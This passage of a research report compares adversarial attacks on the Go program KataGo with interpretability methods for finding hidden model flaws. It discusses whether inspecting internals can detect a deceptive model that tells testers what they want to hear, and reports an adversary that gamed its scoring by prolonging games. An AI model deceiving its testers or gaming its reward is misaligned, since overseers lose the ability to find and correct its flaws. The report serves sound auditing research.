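That study also looks for a way to avoid writing each proof by hand, using a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. On a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories, the method gave a meaningful limit for a single MLP layer but none for the whole model. Much of the error arises when several features affect the same neuron. With only one feature per neuron on each input, a crosscoder trained to avoid this kept about 60% of an MLP layer's performance, compared with 10% without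 that training.

A guarantee of average accuracy can also leave many failures for an attacker to exploit. There are 16.8 million sequences of four numbers, so a guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows almost 800,000 failures. The explanation of the mechanism may be more useful than the proof for finding them. Gross and colleagues found that the copying step is reliable only for numbers above about 6. A tester could therefore start with the 2,401 sequences containing only numbers from 0 to 6, although testing every sequence would be just as easy for a model this small.

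### Can inspection show that nothing is wrong?

Developers would like to use internals to show that a model has no hidden flaw, but researchers disagree about whether this will ever be possible. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* describes how the debate intensified in 2025. In March, Google DeepMind's researchers said they would deprioritize sparse autoencoders. In April, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that interpretability might provide an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

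Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founding figures, then argued against relying on such a scan. The usual argument for it is that a deceptive model can tell its testers what they want to hear, but faking its internal computation would be much harder. Nanda once accepted this argument, but now thinks people who make it hold behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. An inspector who finds no mechanism for deception may have missed it, and nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough. The tools also make errors, and networks store many concepts in overlapping sets of neurons. Nanda expects human researchers to keep facing these problems, but is less sure what large numbers of AIs doing research might achieve.

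Nanda concludes that internals should be treated as one imperfect signal among several. The benefit of combining signals depends on whether they fail in different cases. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of serious flaws and internal checks miss 30%. If the misses are independent, the two together miss only 3%. If the internal checks miss every flaw that the tests miss, the two together still miss 10%.

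In *an ambitious vision for interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, argues that the field should aim for full understanding. Gao compares behavioural testing to debugging software by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows the program's whole state, and often reveals wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed. Access to internals could likewise distinguish between two explanations that predict the same behaviour in every available test. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working on a new kind of model.

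Gao's evidence that this is achievable comes from models trained to have few connections, in which his team can explain a simple behaviour with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. By comparison, the circuit for names in GPT-2 small has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, and it leaves out the MLPs. Gao's circuits also pass a harder test, which replaces everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data rather than over examples of the task. But these are new models built to be readable, and Gao acknowledges that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest available measures.

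A commenter on Gao's essay objected that a fully reliable answer to any question about a model requires showing that no structure elsewhere in the model changes the answer. Arguments that aim for less than full reliability are also difficult in practice, because other parts of a network often compensate when a researcher removes one, as they did when researchers removed the name mover attention heads from GPT-2 small.

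One way around the objection is to remove the unexplained part of the model instead of trying to prove it harmless. If developers could build a model from only the parts they understand, there would be no unexplained part left to contain a hidden weakness. This would need explanations that preserve nearly all of a model's ability, and the proofs and circuits so far fall far short of that for large models. The parts that developers believe they understand could also do more than their descriptions suggest.

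If KataGo's developer is right, the calculation that misjudges rings is the same one that correctly judges ordinary groups. A weakness like this may therefore have no bad mechanism to find or remove, and an inspector looking for something suspicious would miss it. An inspector who understood the calculation could look for positions where it fails, and this possibility supports Gao's position more strongly than the prospect of finding hidden deception does.

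## What each approach costs

Training the cyclic attack on KataGo took about a hundred times as much compute as training the earlier pass attack. Reading a network's internals can take far less compute than either, but it requires closer access to the network and more work by experts.

The table gives most costs in the units the researchers used. A GPU is the type of chip used to train and run most neural networks, and a GPU-day is one GPU running for a day. The V100 is an older Nvidia GPU, and the A100, H100 and H200 are its successors. An "added" cost excludes training any earlier adversary that the new one started from.

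| Approach | Computing or data | Human work | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass attack on KataGo | 20.4 V100 GPU-days | Designing and supervising the training | Network outputs |
| Cyclic attack on KataGo | 2,223 V100 GPU-days | The same | Network outputs |
| Cyclic attack, May 2023 network | 1,155 V100 GPU-days added | The same | Network outputs |
| Gift attack, December 2023 network | 1,697 V100 GPU-days added | The same | Network outputs |
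| Cyclic attack, December 2023 network | 1,098 V100 GPU-days added | The same | Network outputs |
| Bigger-ring attack, May 2024 network | 293 V100 GPU-days added | The same | Network outputs |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 5,114 V100 GPU-days for attacks, 282 for defences | The same | Outputs to attack, weights to defend |
| Copying a known attack by hand | No training | A Go expert, three to over 20 tries | Moves only |
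| Reading Leela's preferred move at each layer | One pass per position | Interpreting the result | Weights |
| One linear probe on a chess network | About 130,000 positions | Defining the concept | Activations |
| One sparse autoencoder on a small language model | 12 H100-hours to 352 A100-hours | Naming the features | Activations |
| Sparse replacement layers for Leela | 800 million tokens for training, 100 million for analysis | Writing rules, rating and reading features | Weights and activations |
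| Automated search for a better auditor in Pando | About $600 in API fees over 25.5 hours | Almost none | Gradients and activations |

### Why the first attack on KataGo was cheap

The pass attack exploited a shallow weakness in a program playing without search. Wang and colleagues also tried scripted attacks that needed no training. One, which played random moves along the edge of the board, won 45% of games when the unpatched KataGo played Black without search. The trained adversary reached a 99.9% win rate after only about 92,000 training games. None of the scripted attacks worked well once KataGo used at least 4 search visits per move.

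The cyclic attack took more computing because the adversary trained against a version of KataGo that used search. The computing needed for a training game grows in proportion to KataGo's visits, and by the end of training KataGo was using 131,072 visits per move. One pass through KataGo's network also takes about 48 times as many operations as one through the adversary's smaller network. As a result, the adversary's training used 14% as much computing as KataGo's, despite involving less than 2% as many games.

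Much of the computing added little to the adversary's win rate. It won 65% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits after 750 GPU-days, and 94% after 1,206. Another 1,017 GPU-days raised the rate to 95.7%.

The 14% figure assumes that KataGo's training took 15,881 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues gave as a minimum. Tseng and colleagues later raised the estimate for the same network to 21,681 GPU-days, partly because KataGo had searched more deeply later in its training. By that estimate, the cyclic attack used 10% of KataGo's training compute instead of 14%, and the pass attack used about 0.09% instead of 0.13%.

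Later attacks did not always take more compute. Retraining the adversary against the December 2023 network took 1,098 GPU-days, but the bigger-ring attack on the stronger May 2024 network took only 293. Both started from the same earlier adversary, which had itself taken 3,378. Against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits, the bigger-ring attack won 35% of games and the retrained adversary won 27%. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the longer run had an overlong training schedule and happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring. The compute used in one successful attack is therefore only an upper limit on the compute needed to beat a program.

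Fixing a known weakness takes much less computing than finding a new one. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, each new attack took between 238 and 1,195 GPU-days and each defence between 8 and 85. Overall, the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences, which limited how many rounds the team could run. If internals could suggest new attacks, they would save the most computing at that stage. Tseng and colleagues propose trying latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's activations directly instead of searching for inputs that would disturb them.

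Once an adversary has found a weakness, a person can sometimes exploit it without computer assistance, as Kellin Pelrine did with the cyclic attack. But copying an attack takes expertise and does not always work. Pelrine's attempts at the gift attack failed when KataGo searched more.

### Computing costs of reading internals

The least demanding internal methods need very little computing. Reading Leela's layers requires no training and only one pass through the network per position. A linear probe needs more, because a researcher has to record activations for many labelled positions. The 130,000 positions typical of the AlphaZero study would take about as many passes as KataGo makes in part of one game (40 to 60 moves at 4,096 visits each, allowing for earlier results that it reuses).

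Large collections of probes take more compute. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), the two largest items in a budget of 1,000 to 1,200 H200-hours were recording activations for probes and training transcoders, the sparse replacements for MLP layers that circuit tracing uses. Fitting the probes also took several thousand CPU-hours.

Published costs for a single sparse autoencoder vary widely:

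- about 12 hours on one H100 for 1.5 billion tokens of text, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026)
- about 24 hours on one A100, in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)
- 116 A100-hours for one layer of a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 352 for one layer of a model with 1.5 billion, in *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026)

The last two autoencoders used the same text and the same ratio of features to dimensions, so a model's size is a poor guide to the cost.

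Wang and colleagues measured how fast different GPUs generate Go games. By their conversion rates, 116 to 352 A100-hours is roughly 14 to 47 V100 GPU-days, which is close to the compute used for the pass attack and at most about 2% of that used for the cyclic attack. This comparison is rough because training an autoencoder is a different kind of work from generating games, and because conversion rates depend heavily on the setup. Tseng and colleagues did not tune their setup for the H100, which generated Go games at barely a third of the speed of an older GPU.

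One autoencoder covers only one layer at one setting. A typical setup in *DLM-Scope* (2026) trains 36 for each model, covering six layers at six levels of sparsity. Larger models need more compute. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares models before and after chat training, and its experiments on models with 1 to 2 billion parameters took about 180 H100-hours in total. The estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model is two and a half to three times as high. All these models are small by 2026 standards, so the figures can't be applied directly to the largest ones.

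Evaluating an autoencoder can take more GPU time than training it. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* reports 500 to 650 H100-hours for evaluation, compared with about 100 for training. But it tested many intermediate versions, and each of the nearly 1,500 evaluations took less than half an hour. The evaluation in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* took 10 minutes.

### The cost of expert reading

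None of these GPU budgets includes the time people spend working out what the features mean. Lin and colleagues trained replacement layers for Leela on 800 million tokens, or 12.5 million chess positions, since each square is a token. The layers contain 491,520 features in total. At one minute per feature, a person would need more than 8,000 hours to look at them all.

Lin and colleagues instead selected features. They published hand-written rules for 21 of them, had three chess players rate a sample for consistency, and traced the missed checkmate in detail. A token count doesn't measure how long this work took, so a fair comparison with an attack would have to include those hours.

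Access can also be a major constraint. KataGo's weights are public, so anyone with enough GPUs can attack the program or read its activations. An outsider testing a closed model usually has to pay for each query and can't see its activations without the developer's agreement. Wang and colleagues suggest that attackers could spend less by developing an attack on an open program and then using it on a closed one.

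### The cost of false leads

A won game confirms an attack by itself. An idea based on internals still has to be tested, and most ideas may turn out to be wrong. Suppose that finding a lead costs R, testing it costs T, and a share q of leads turn out to be right. The average cost of each confirmed weakness is then

(R + T) / q

Reading internals saves money only if finding and testing leads until one proves right costs less than finding the weakness by attack. If one lead in ten is right and an attack costs 293 GPU-days, each lead must cost less than the equivalent of about 29 GPU-days to find and test, including people's time. Training any tools beforehand is an extra cost.

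Testing a lead about a language model may take only a few prompts. Checking whether KataGo misjudges a Go position takes just as little effort, but showing that an opponent can reach that position may require training an adversary. In that case, T alone can be nearly as large as the effort an ordinary attack takes.

Attackers waste computing too. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it had learned to prolong games to the move limit, possibly because this ended them while it was ahead on the board, even in positions it would have lost if play had continued. At one point 59% of its training games ended this way, and the researchers had to change the scoring twice to stop it. They also think that, in the fourth round of attack and defence, 420 of the attack's 1,195 GPU-days went on a stage they could have skipped.

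It is also hard to know when to abandon an attack, because a tester can't tell from early results whether training will take off or stall. The original cyclic adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly improved. A later adversary did well against KataGo at 512 visits, but its training stalled before it could beat KataGo with more search.

Published totals often leave out such waste. For the attack on the vision transformer, Tseng and colleagues report 409 added GPU-days, their estimate for a run with better settings. The actual run took 711. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* estimates that the whole project used two to three times as much computing as its listed experiments.

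### One-time costs and costs per question

A sparse autoencoder or an adversary takes a lot of compute to train but little to use afterwards. How long either remains useful depends on how much the target changes. After KataGo's developer added positions from two attacks to its training data, the cyclic attack's win rate fell from 65% against the December 2023 network to 3% against the May 2024 network, both at 4,096 visits. The gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits. The earlier training was still useful, because the 293 GPU-day attack started from an old adversary.

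Researchers can also reuse interpretability tools. For Pando, Zhong and colleagues chose a model that already had public sparse autoencoders and transcoders, so they did not have to train their own.

Other work has to be repeated for every question. On each chess position, about 57,600 features are active across Leela's replacement layers. Tracing a move by removing them one at a time would take that many forward passes, which is still little compute compared with training an adversary. The results also have to be interpreted afresh for each position, and that is harder to speed up.

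In the AIMO contest on predicting robustness, Štefánik and colleagues allow each entry one hour per problem on a machine with eight GPUs, or up to 240 GPU-hours for the 30 planned test problems. They also created a separate track for models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, because methods such as sparse autoencoders take a lot of computing to train.

Using a model's internals saves the most work when one easy measurement replaces many tests. The clearest example is Land and Bartolo's shortlist of under-trained tokens, which let them find most of the failures in one model without testing the whole vocabulary.

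### How AI agents change the costs

In Pando, an AI agent searched for a better auditor for about $8 per variant, while people only managed the process and offered general encouragement. The agent discarded more than 45 attempts, which hardly matters at that price. But the search improved accuracy very little, so inexpensive attempts could not make up for the lack of a better signal.

Agents can't yet take over all the work of interpreting features. In April 2026, Lin and colleagues reported that language models still struggled to interpret Leela's features reliably, even when given the board and the squares where each feature was active. Newer models may do better, but someone will still have to check their interpretations, perhaps with rules like the ones Lin and colleagues wrote by hand.

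Agents also reduce the work of testing a model from outside. In AuditBench, the most successful tools all relied on a helper model to write and run the prompts. An agent would help less with an attack on a Go program, where most of the compute goes to generating games, but it might still save some by catching bad settings or a stalled run early. When a model's weights are public, attackers can use agents to read its internals as well.
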